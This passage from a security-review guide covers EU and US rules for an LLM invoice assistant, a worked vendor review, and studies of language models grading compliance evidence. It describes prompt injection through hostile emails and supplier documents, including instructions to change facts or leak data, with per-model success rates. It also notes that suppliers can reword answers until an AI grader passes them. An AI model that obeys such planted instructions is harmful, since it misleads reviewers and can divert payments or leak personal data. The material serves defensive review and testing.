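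Direct injection is a harder case because the attacker can be an authorised user, such as a clerk who gets the assistant to reveal its approval rules. The vendor could argue that the clerk isn't an "unauthorised third party", and a regulator could reply that permission to use the assistant doesn't include permission to override its rules. No regulator has had to decide, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

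The general duty also covers a compromised library, because an attacker who corrupts the gateway can alter what the system does. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft Act by the European Commission's research centre, concluded that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system and not only to the model, so a model provider's system card isn't enough.

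Article 15 doesn't set a pass mark. The maker must keep a technical file with dated and signed test reports, and tell customers in the instructions what level of cybersecurity it tested for. For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses its own system. A regulator could object to a weak injection test, but the Act doesn't specify how many attacks a strong test needs.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

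The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

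Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for products built on language models, since many vendors change models several times a year. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model is a significant design change, but a vendor would struggle to argue that it never counts as one, because the model largely determines what the product does.

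Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025 and aren't affected by the postponement. These companies must give vendors documentation about a model's abilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also do adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The invoice assistant's vendor can therefore already ask its model provider for that documentation, even though the assistant isn't high-risk.

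### What suppliers must provide under Article 25

Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to have a written agreement. It must set out the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this is meant to let makers comply even when they rely on other companies' inputs.

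For a high-risk version of the invoice assistant, the vendor would need such an agreement with its model provider. The agreement could give the vendor notice of model changes and a way to test new versions before they go live. The July amendments also allow fines for either side if it ignores this duty.

The duty doesn't extend to suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The publishers of LiteLLM's free library and of a small open-source embedding model would therefore be exempt. The exemption is understandable, since volunteers can't negotiate a contract with every company that downloads their code. But it means Article 25 doesn't help a vendor with the kind of component that attackers compromised twice in 2026.

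A customer can also take on the vendor's duties by changing a system's purpose. A customer that used the invoice assistant to decide which sole traders deserve credit would become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* would then require the original vendor to supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. The vendor can avoid these requirements by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A reviewer should look for such a statement in the contract, because it could leave the customer responsible for a system the customer can't inspect.

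### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It covers far more products than the AI Act's high-risk rules, but its scope depends on where the software runs. The Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, adds that a web application used only through a browser generally isn't a product under the Act.

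Now suppose the vendor gives customers a connector to install on their own servers. The connector is a product, and the vendor's online service becomes part of it if the answer to three questions is yes:

1. Does the service process data at a distance from the product?
2. Would the product lose one of its functions without it?
3. Did the manufacturer design the service, or have someone design it under its responsibility?

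The vendor's own online code would meet all three conditions. The hosted language model probably wouldn't meet the third, because the model provider designed it for the general market. Two vendors with almost identical assistants could therefore have very different duties if only one offers an installable connector.

### Components, SBOMs and tests

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and reduce them to an appropriate level. According to Orrick, the manufacturer can't base that level on its own risk tolerance or costs. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001, which lets the person responsible for a risk accept what remains of it. For example, a vendor might have to remove its assistant's ability to send payments without approval, even if the vendor's managers were willing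 to accept the risk.

The Act also requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" on third-party components, including open-source ones, so that they don't make the product insecure (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces the text). The Act's introduction suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it. Neither check would have revealed the malicious LiteLLM release on the morning it came out. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed.

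The manufacturer must also keep an SBOM. Unlike CISA's voluntary guidance, the Act requires it to cover only top-level dependencies, so the SBOM could leave out a copy of LiteLLM that was installed as a dependency of an agent framework. The manufacturer doesn't have to show customers the SBOM, but a regulator can demand it.

The Act's testing duty is more useful against prompt injection. Manufacturers must test their products regularly, and Orrick reports that repeating the same tests unchanged isn't enough. They must consider whether new threats require new tests. A vendor that tested with the same 300 hostile invoices every quarter for three years would probably fall short. The guidance comes closer to requiring adaptive testing than Article 15 does, although it doesn't specify a level of effort for testers.

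Open-source projects have lighter duties. Under the guidance, a company that offers both free and paid versions of its software is only a "steward" of the free one, and the Act exempts stewards from fines. A company that builds the free version into its own product is still responsible for that product's security.

### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting duty is now in force, and it includes products that were already on sale, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) points out. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event to its national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

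- An actively exploited vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker has already used. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.
- A severe incident is one that seriously affects the product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second.

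A flaw that only researchers are known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak, doesn't trigger the first duty.

The second duty covers attacks like those on LiteLLM. The guidance doesn't treat a manufacturer's build pipeline as part of its product, so a product assessment may barely cover it. However, the Act's introduction gives malicious code in a release channel as an example of a severe incident. The manufacturer would therefore have to report such an attack even though the weakness was outside the product.

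### How the Cyber Resilience Act meets the AI Act

Some products, such as recruitment software that employers install, will fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The July amendments added this rule to the AI Act itself. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which the maker has to demonstrate separately.

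The rule saves work, but it means a general security assessment may decide whether an AI product is secure enough. If the assessor concentrates on login checks and software updates, prompt injection may get little attention. However, the Cyber Resilience Act's introduction tells makers of high-risk AI to consider attempts to alter a system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A reviewer should check that the risk assessment behind the declaration mentions prompt injection.

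As of late July 2026, no standard had the official status that lets manufacturers who follow it presume they comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The core standards were due by the end of October.

### Duties that reach online services

Two other EU laws, NIS2 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, cover online services that fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, according to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

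NIS2 covers important sectors, including cloud computing, which includes software sold as a service according to the Cyber Resilience Act's introduction (Prighter, *Recital 12*). Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt. A vendor with 80 employees would probably have to manage its security risks, including those from direct suppliers, and report significant incidents. The details depend on each country's law because NIS2 is a directive.

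The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. If a bank uses the invoice assistant, the bank carries most of the duties, but it passes many of them on to the vendor by contract:

- The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. Springlex's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) contains the official templates.
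- The contract must oblige the vendor to help when an incident affects its service.
- If the assistant supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the vendor, and it must test the system at least once a year.

Processing customers' payments is almost certainly a critical function for the bank, but paying its stationery suppliers probably isn't. For critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, so it could include the model provider. It probably wouldn't include LiteLLM's free library, because it comes without a contract.

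DORA's list of possible tests includes penetration tests and analyses of open-source software, but not prompt injection tests. A bank can still demand one in its contract. This may be the strongest power any customer of the assistant has, because the bank's regulator can ask why the bank didn't use it.

The GDPR also applies to the assistant, because invoices and emails contain people's names, addresses and sometimes bank details. It requires both the customer and the vendor to protect this data appropriately and, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing their security measures. Unlike Article 15, this duty already applies, whether or not the assistant is high-risk and wherever its software runs. For most vendors of online LLM products, the GDPR is therefore the best legal reason to test for data leaks through injection. It gives them less reason to test for injections that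 divert a payment without exposing anyone's data.

### United States: NIST guidance and federal purchasing

NIST publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies use. It is now developing "overlays" for AI. An overlay is a set of controls from the catalogue, with added guidance, that fits a particular kind of system (NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned subjects:

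- assistants based on large language models
- predictive AI
- single agents
- teams of agents
- security for AI developers

At the time of the renaming, NIST had published an annotated outline for predictive AI, and its project page listed no draft for assistants or agents. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. A vendor that claims to follow NIST's overlay for LLM assistants should therefore explain which document it means. The overlays will be optional for companies, and NIST invites them to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

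Two finished NIST documents are more useful now. The first, a March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, is the only publication listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). It covers indirect prompt injection, poisoning and supply-chain attacks, so a reviewer can use it to check that a vendor's risk assessment includes all three. The second, SP 800-218A, adapts NIST's secure-development practices to generative AI and recommends, for example, checking the integrity of training data before use. NIST (2025) has proposed mapping its control catalogue to SP 800-218A to help AI developers. Neither document binds a private company unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

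In 2022, the White House budget office began requiring federal agencies to get a signed statement from software makers that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and can still ask for the signed statement or a software bill of materials (SBOM), so vendors have to check each contract. A company that knowingly gives the government a false statement to win a contract may be liable under the False Claims Act.

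### United States: misleading claims about security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including false claims about security, without a law that mentions AI. In 2025 it accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security. The resulting order requires GoDaddy to run a proper security programme and have outsiders assess it.

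Another FTC case from 2025 is a closer match for claims about injection filters. Workado advertised a tool as 98% accurate at recognising AI-written text, but the FTC alleged that it had been developed mainly for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A vendor that advertises "99% of prompt injections blocked" based on tests in a clerk's chat box would have a similar problem if customers used its product to read suppliers' emails.

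The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims encourages vendors to be accurate, but it doesn't oblige them to make any claims, and a vendor that never mentions prompt injection can't mislead anyone about its test results. The FTC can still treat poor security as unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, but that is usually harder to prove than a false statement. Reviewers can make the power over deceptive claims more useful by getting specific answers from vendors in writing.

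### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own code.

Several of the principles would help with the invoice assistant. Developers should give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems. They should test it before release, preferably with independent testers, and treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. A company that uses a poorly documented model or component should be able to justify the choice. But like the laws, the code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

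ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Customers outside the UK can therefore cite a precise document in their contracts. But following the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, so a vendor would still have to show that it meets Article 15.

### Which reports are due when an injected email leaks data

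Suppose a hidden instruction in a supplier's email causes the invoice assistant to send the names and bank details of 900 sole traders to an outside server. The vendor's engineers confirm what happened at 09:00 on a Monday, and the vendor tells the affected customer at 15:00. The table shows the EU reports that could follow.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
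| GDPR | Vendor to customer | Without undue delay | The leak includes personal data |
| GDPR | Customer to the data protection authority | Thursday 15:00 | Unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR | Customer to the sole traders | Without undue delay | The risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | Vendor to the national authority or response team | Tuesday 09:00, Thursday 09:00 and a month after that | NIS2 covers the vendor and the incident is significant |
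| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor to the response team and ENISA | Tuesday 09:00, Thursday 09:00 and 14 days after a fix | The weakness is in a product that customers install |
| DORA | Customer to its financial regulator | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and by Tuesday 15:00 | The customer is a financial firm |
| AI Act | Vendor to the market surveillance authority | Within 15 days | The system is high-risk and the incident is serious, in practice from December 2027 |

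The first four rows matter most for an ordinary customer of the online-only assistant. Bank details can help a fraudster impersonate someone, so the customer would probably have to notify the authority and perhaps the sole traders. Under the EU's detailed rules for cloud providers, a breach of customers' data is significant if it appears malicious, so the vendor would probably have to report it too. Neither report replaces the other, because the two companies have separate duties and report to different authorities.

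If the customer is a bank, it must send further DORA reports within 72 hours of the first one and then a month later. Under the AI Act, a few reports would go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when the same company makes both the model and the high-risk system.

These duties depend little on how the attack entered the system. If the malicious version of LiteLLM had sent the same bank details to a criminal, the customer would still have had 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

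The UK's data protection law also gives the customer 72 hours to tell the regulator. In the United States, reporting duties depend on state law. California generally requires a company to notify affected residents within 30 days. Many states' laws cover a bank account number only if it leaks together with a code or password that gives access to the account, so a leak of account numbers alone might have to be reported in Ireland but not in California.

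These EU deadlines may change. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to amend the GDPR and NIS2, among other laws, so a vendor should check the current text before writing its incident plan.

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when a company becomes aware of it, but a successful prompt injection can be hard to notice. A vendor that keeps no record of the assistant's outgoing connections may never learn of a leak, in which case the time limit never starts. The vendor could still be breaking its duty to protect the data, but a regulator would have to hear about the leak from someone else.

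Companies can also disagree about when awareness began. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has established the incident with reasonable certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA's reporting platform opened without recording when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the manufacturer has to prove this from its own records. Under the GDPR, the customer's 72 hours normally start when the vendor informs it. The vendor must do so "without undue delay", a phrase that leaves some room for dispute. A customer can limit such disputes by requiring notice within a fixed time, such as 12 hours. It should also ask the vendor to rehearse the leak on a test system, using a planted email, and time how long its staff take to notice.

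## How would a reviewer assess one product from start to finish?

In this invented example, a security analyst at a building-supplies wholesaler reviews the invoice assistant in November 2026. The wholesaler's finance director decides whether the accounts department may use it. The vendor's answers, the test results and the sums of money are also invented.

### Scope and data flows

The analyst first lists what the review covers: release 4.2 of the assistant, the exact version of the hosted model, both connectors and the wholesaler's own settings. The analyst includes the settings because the wholesaler's administrator chose which credentials to give the accounting connector, and an audit of the vendor wouldn't examine that choice. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of AI customers to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits.

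The analyst then lists everything that moves into, through and out of the product.

| What moves | Route | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Supplier to mailbox connector to context window | Anyone who knows the address |
| Contract passages | Contract store to embedding model to context window | Suppliers' lawyers, or the embedding model's publisher |
| The whole context window | Vendor's code to gateway library to model provider | Anyone who compromises the gateway |
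| Supplier records and draft payments | Accounting system to connector and back | A hijacked model, within the connector's permissions |
| Software updates | Package registry to the vendor's build system to the product | Anyone who can publish a package that the product needs |
| Copies of past requests | Vendor's code to a support log, kept for 30 days | The vendor's support staff |

The vendor's product description didn't mention the support log. The analyst found it by comparing the description with the vendor's privacy policy. For tools and plugins, the Cloud Security Alliance similarly recommends that the auditor check the vendor's inventory against its technical documentation and architecture diagrams.

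The review doesn't cover how the provider trained the hosted model, because the analyst can't examine that. The analyst records the gap so that the finance director knows what nobody has checked.

### Questions for the vendor

The analyst can use a published questionnaire instead of writing one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers each control, with 320 questions in total (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and has a section where the supplier justifies its answers with evidence. American universities use another questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which gained new AI questions in EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025). The University of Massachusetts requires the HECVAT from every supplier of AI products (UMass).

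The analyst picks five questions that apply directly to the assistant. Three come from HECVAT, as paraphrased in an unofficial guide. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions* covers whether the model starts with minimal permissions, *Limiting Multiple LLM Plugin Calls* covers chains of tools set off by a single request, and *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options* covers switching AI features off. The fourth question, about dependencies, comes from the University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*. The fifth is based on a control in the AI Controls Matrix about separating instructions from data.

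| Question | Weak answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do by default? | "We follow the principle of least privilege." | "It can read supplier records and create drafts. A permission list is attached, and you can attempt a payment in the test account." |
| How many tools can one email set off? | "We have guardrails against misuse." | "Four at most. The code refuses a fifth call, and a log of a refusal is attached." |
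| Can we switch the AI features off? | "Customers are always in control." | "Your administrator can switch off drafting for one user or for everyone. It takes effect within a minute." |
| How do you monitor vulnerabilities in dependencies? | "We use industry-leading tools." | "We scan daily. The last alert about the gateway came on 3 November, and we upgraded on 5 November. The ticket is attached." |
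| How does the model tell instructions from data? | "Our prompts clearly separate the two." | "We mark email text as untrusted, but the model sometimes follows it anyway. Our test results are attached." |

If a checkable answer is wrong, the analyst can prove it. The last answer is also an admission of weakness, which makes it more credible because no current model reliably separates instructions from data.

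HECVAT Pro lists a weight of 10 for the question on permissions and 5 for the question on switching features off. If a reviewer only added up the weighted scores, several good answers could offset a connector with unlimited access. The analyst therefore treats limited permissions as a condition of use.

### Evidence from the vendor

The analyst uses the vendor's answers to decide what to ask to see. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests requesting a list of each agent's role, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take, along with SBOMs and logs of adversarial tests. It also expects each past finding to have an owner, a status and proof of the fix.

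| Request | What the vendor sends | What the analyst does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list of four tools, none of which edits records | Compares it with an export from the wholesaler's accounting system, which shows that the connector's account can edit supplier records |
| Component lists | An SBOM and an AIBOM for release 4.2, but no lock file | Asks for the last build log, which shows that the installer took the newest gateway version it found |
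| Model versions | The pinned version and 30 days of request logs | Confirms that the vendor's tests used the same version |
| Test reports | 500 attacks typed into the chat box, with no successes | Notes that none of the attacks arrived by email |
| Past findings | Six, all marked as fixed | Repeats two of the attacks, and both fail |
| Incident plan | Nine pages, including a list of credentials to replace | Asks for a rehearsal with a planted leak, which the vendor's staff notice after seven hours |

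The vendor's permission list was accurate about the tools the vendor offers the model, but the accounting system's export showed what the connector's credentials allow. The wholesaler's administrator had granted the extra permission as instructed in the vendor's setup guide.

### The test plan and its results

Because the vendor never tested hostile emails, the analyst hires a tester for a week to attack a copy of the assistant that uses a dummy mailbox and dummy accounts. Before the test, the analyst and the finance director set two pass marks, so that no one can later choose a standard the product has already met. The assistant may produce no more than one wrong draft from 300 hostile emails, and the clerks must reject at least 36 of 40 false drafts.

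| Test | Trials | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails prepared in advance | 200 | No wrong drafts |
| Hostile emails revised after the tester has studied the first 200 | 100 | Two drafts to the attacker's account, both from scanned invoices. A clerk rejects both. |
| Ordinary invoices | 100 | 96 correct drafts, and four invoices sent to a clerk unnecessarily |
| False drafts placed directly in the clerks' queue | 40, among 400 genuine drafts | The clerks reject 34 |
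| Editing a dummy supplier's bank details with the connector's credentials | 1 | The accounting system allows it |
| Building the product with an altered gateway package | 1 | The installer accepts it |

The assistant misses the first pass mark, and the clerks miss the second. The attack success rate is 0.7% across all 300 emails but 2% among those the tester revised, and a determined fraudster would also revise their emails.

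The approval step stopped both wrong drafts, but this is weak evidence because clerks who notice only half of all wrong drafts would still catch both a quarter of the time. The queue test, in which the clerks missed six of 40 (15%), gives a better estimate. The last two tests need only one attempt each because their results don't depend on the model.

### Three findings

The analyst rates likelihood as low if the chance of harm within a year is below 5%, medium up to a third, and high above that. Impact is low below €5,000, medium up to €50,000, and high above that. Another reviewer could choose different limits, but stating the ones used lets the finance director see what "medium" means.

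| Finding | Likelihood | Impact | Required before use | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connector's credentials can edit suppliers' bank details | Low | High | Remove the permission | Someone restores it later | IT director |
| A scanned invoice can put the wrong account number on a draft | Medium | Medium | A second approver for payments above €10,000 | A wrong payment of up to €10,000 gets past one clerk | Finance director, until 1 March 2027 |
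| The vendor's build installs new gateway versions unchecked | Medium | High | A lock file and a three-day wait for new versions | A malicious release goes unnoticed for more than three days | IT director |

The connector has permission to edit suppliers' bank details. The model has no tool for editing records, so a hostile email alone couldn't change those details, but an attacker who compromised the connector could replace a supplier's account number with their own. The wholesaler's payments to that supplier would then go to the attacker, and a clerk who checked the account number against the supplier's record would find a match. This is unlikely, but removing the permission takes ten minutes and costs nothing, so the analyst sees no reason to accept the risk.

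If 2% of revised emails fool the assistant and clerks miss 15% of the false drafts, about 0.3% of these emails lead to a payment to the wrong account. A fraudster who sends 100 has about a 26% chance of at least one success. The analyst guesses that there is an even chance of such an attempt in any year, which makes the yearly risk about 13%, but this guess is the weakest part of the estimate. The true risk could be higher because the calculation assumes that the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and a hijacked model could write a convincing reason for the payment.

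The vendor agrees to change its code by 1 March so that account numbers come from the wholesaler's records. Until then, the finance director signs this statement:

> I accept the risk that the assistant drafts, and one clerk approves, a payment of up to €10,000 to the wrong account. This acceptance ends on 1 March 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model.

The finance director signs it because they are responsible for the money and could choose to keep processing invoices by hand. The analyst can estimate the risk but wouldn't bear the loss. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to look for a formal acceptance when a customer postpones a fix.

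**Unchecked gateway versions.** Malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI for about two and a half hours in March and for less than two hours in October. A vendor that built its product once a day, at a random time, and always used the newest version would have had almost a one-in-five chance of installing at least one of them. The impact is high because the gateway runs on a machine that also holds the wholesaler's mailbox and accounting credentials.

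The vendor makes the required changes, and the analyst repeats the two failed tests. This time the accounting system blocks the edit and the installer rejects the altered package. The accounts department can then start using the assistant, with the second approver in place.

### Contract terms

The wholesaler puts what it has agreed with the vendor into the contract, because the analyst's report doesn't bind the vendor.

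- **Changes:** the vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, a connector, a tool or a permission. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it tells the wholesaler the same day.
- **Going back:** the wholesaler can return to the previous version for 30 days. For the hosted model, the vendor can promise this only while the provider still offers the old version.
- **Incidents:** the vendor reports a confirmed incident within 12 hours, including one that began at a supplier.
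- **Fixes:** the vendor supplies proof of the March change. If it misses the date, the wholesaler can leave without paying a penalty.
- **Testing:** the wholesaler may attack a test copy twice a year and after any major change.
- **Liability:** the vendor's standard contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are €9,000. One diverted invoice for €18,400 would exceed that, so the wholesaler negotiates a higher limit for payments sent to the wrong account.

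### What triggers a new review

The vendor updates some library almost every week, so repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical. Instead, the contract lists which checks each kind of change could invalidate.

| Change | What the analyst repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a major change to the system prompt | Hostile emails, including newly revised ones, and ordinary invoices |
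| New connector or tool | The data-flow table, the permission export and a reading of the tool's description |
| Wider permission, such as sending payments | The full review, with a new acceptance of the remaining risk |
| New kind of input, such as voice messages | Hostile examples of that input |
| New version of an ordinary library | Nothing, if the lock file and waiting period still work |
| Attack on the vendor or one of its components | A search for affected systems, and proof that old credentials no longer work |
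| No significant change for a year | A shorter test with new attacks |

The second approval is one of the wholesaler's own controls, so removing it should trigger a new decision even if the vendor changes nothing.

### Reviews carried out with language models

The vendor's SOC 2 report, policies and test logs could run to several hundred pages, and the analyst may want to have a language model read them. Whistic, for example, already sells a tool that searches suppliers' documents and summarises SOC 2 reports. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar for universities, covered the uses of AI in reading suppliers' answers and doubts about its reliability.

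The Cloud Security Alliance also uses a model, Valid-AI-ted, to grade suppliers' self-assessments. A supplier of AI products needs a pass from Valid-AI-ted and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reach Level 2 of the STAR for AI programme (Cloud Security Alliance). At launch, members could resubmit as often as they liked and other companies up to ten times, and each attempt returned a score for every question (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). A supplier could use that feedback to fix a real weakness or just to reword its answer until it passed, and a system that reads only the answers would have trouble distinguishing the two.

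*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington thesis by Bhaladhare (2026), measured how closely a language model's scores match people's. Bhaladhare wrote 30 controls and created fictional evidence for three companies with weak, moderate and strong security. The model scored each control from 0 to 5 for each company, producing 90 assessments. A graduate student with some audit experience and a professional auditor scored the same controls without seeing the model's scores.

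The two people gave the same score on 65 of the 90 controls, or 72.2%. The model agreed with their average on 73, or 81.1%. These figures don't show that the model was more reliable than the people, because the model only had to come within half a point of their average. If one person gave a 3 and the other a 4, either score from the model counted as agreement. The thesis also reports inconsistent model scores for the strongest company, giving it 71% overall but an average of 4.03 out of 5, which would be 81%.

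The disagreements are more useful to a reviewer than the overall rate:

- When the weakest company said it did adversarial testing but supplied no document, both people gave it a 3 and the model gave it a 1. The model's strictness seems right here, since anyone can make such a claim.
- When a company submitted a document on the wrong subject as evidence of privacy controls, the model gave it a 3 and both people gave it a 2.
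- The software passed three Word files to the model as unreadable code, and the model scored those controls too low. After a manual review of the files, the scores rose to 3, 3 and 4.

The order of the questions can matter as well. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four small models judge 49 AI responses against legal and other requirements. The models agreed with the reference answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models may do better. A reviewer can check for this effect of order by asking the questions in two orders and having a person settle any differences, much as Dussert recommends when judges disagree.

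### Injection attacks on compliance documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested what happens when a supplier tries to manipulate the model, which neither of those studies measured. They had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, such as safety summaries, customs classifications and structured records of suppliers' offers. They put hostile instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, telling the model to ignore part of its task, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or leak information.

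Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The rate for suppliers' offers was 62.8%. A supplier normally controls its own documents but not the reviewer's prompt, so the 57.0% success rate for instructions inside documents is more relevant than the 73.2% rate for instructions added to the prompt.

These averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
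|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

Three of the five are small open models, and newer models are now available, so a reviewer with a current leading model shouldn't expect a 65% failure rate. The paper also calls its Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in others, so it's unclear which version produced the best result.

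Instructions to change a fact were the most successful type for every task. They worked in 45% of trials on Claude and 100% on GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. In a vendor review, the equivalent might be a sentence in an appendix saying that a failed test has since passed. The same sentence could fool a person, who might nonetheless ask for the new result.

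Claude sometimes reported the attack. In one case, it ignored an instruction to change a price to $0.01, gave the correct total of $11,040 and warned the reader. In another, it warned about a confidential reference number but repeated the number in the warning. The researchers used software to search the output for text indicating that an attack had worked, so a warning that quoted a false value might have counted as a successful attack. They didn't check whether the models' documents were otherwise correct.

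### Handling supplier documents that a model will read

OpenAI advises companies that deploy agents to assume that context is untrusted and to prevent it from authorising consequential actions by itself. For the analyst, this means that nothing in a supplier's file should be able to approve the supplier. A cautious procedure would be:

1. Check that the confidentiality agreement allows the wholesaler to send the file to a model provider.
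2. Extract the text and compare it with what a person sees on the page. This can reveal hidden text, and also files that the software failed to read.
3. Use a model without tools, in a new session for each supplier. It should have no access to other suppliers' files or to the system that records approvals.
4. Ask the model where the document addresses each question and have it quote the passage. Ordinary software can check that the quotation is in the file, but a person has to read it in context, because a planted sentence would pass that check.
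5. Confirm important facts from a source that the supplier doesn't control, such as the audit firm or a test.
6. Have a person read the evidence for every high-impact risk in full and make the decision.

The analyst can also test the procedure by adding a harmless false statement to a copy of an old report and checking whether anyone notices. In the wholesaler's review, the fifth step would have mattered most. All the vendor's documents stated that the assistant couldn't edit supplier records, and only the export from the wholesaler's own accounting system showed that the connector's credentials allowed such edits.
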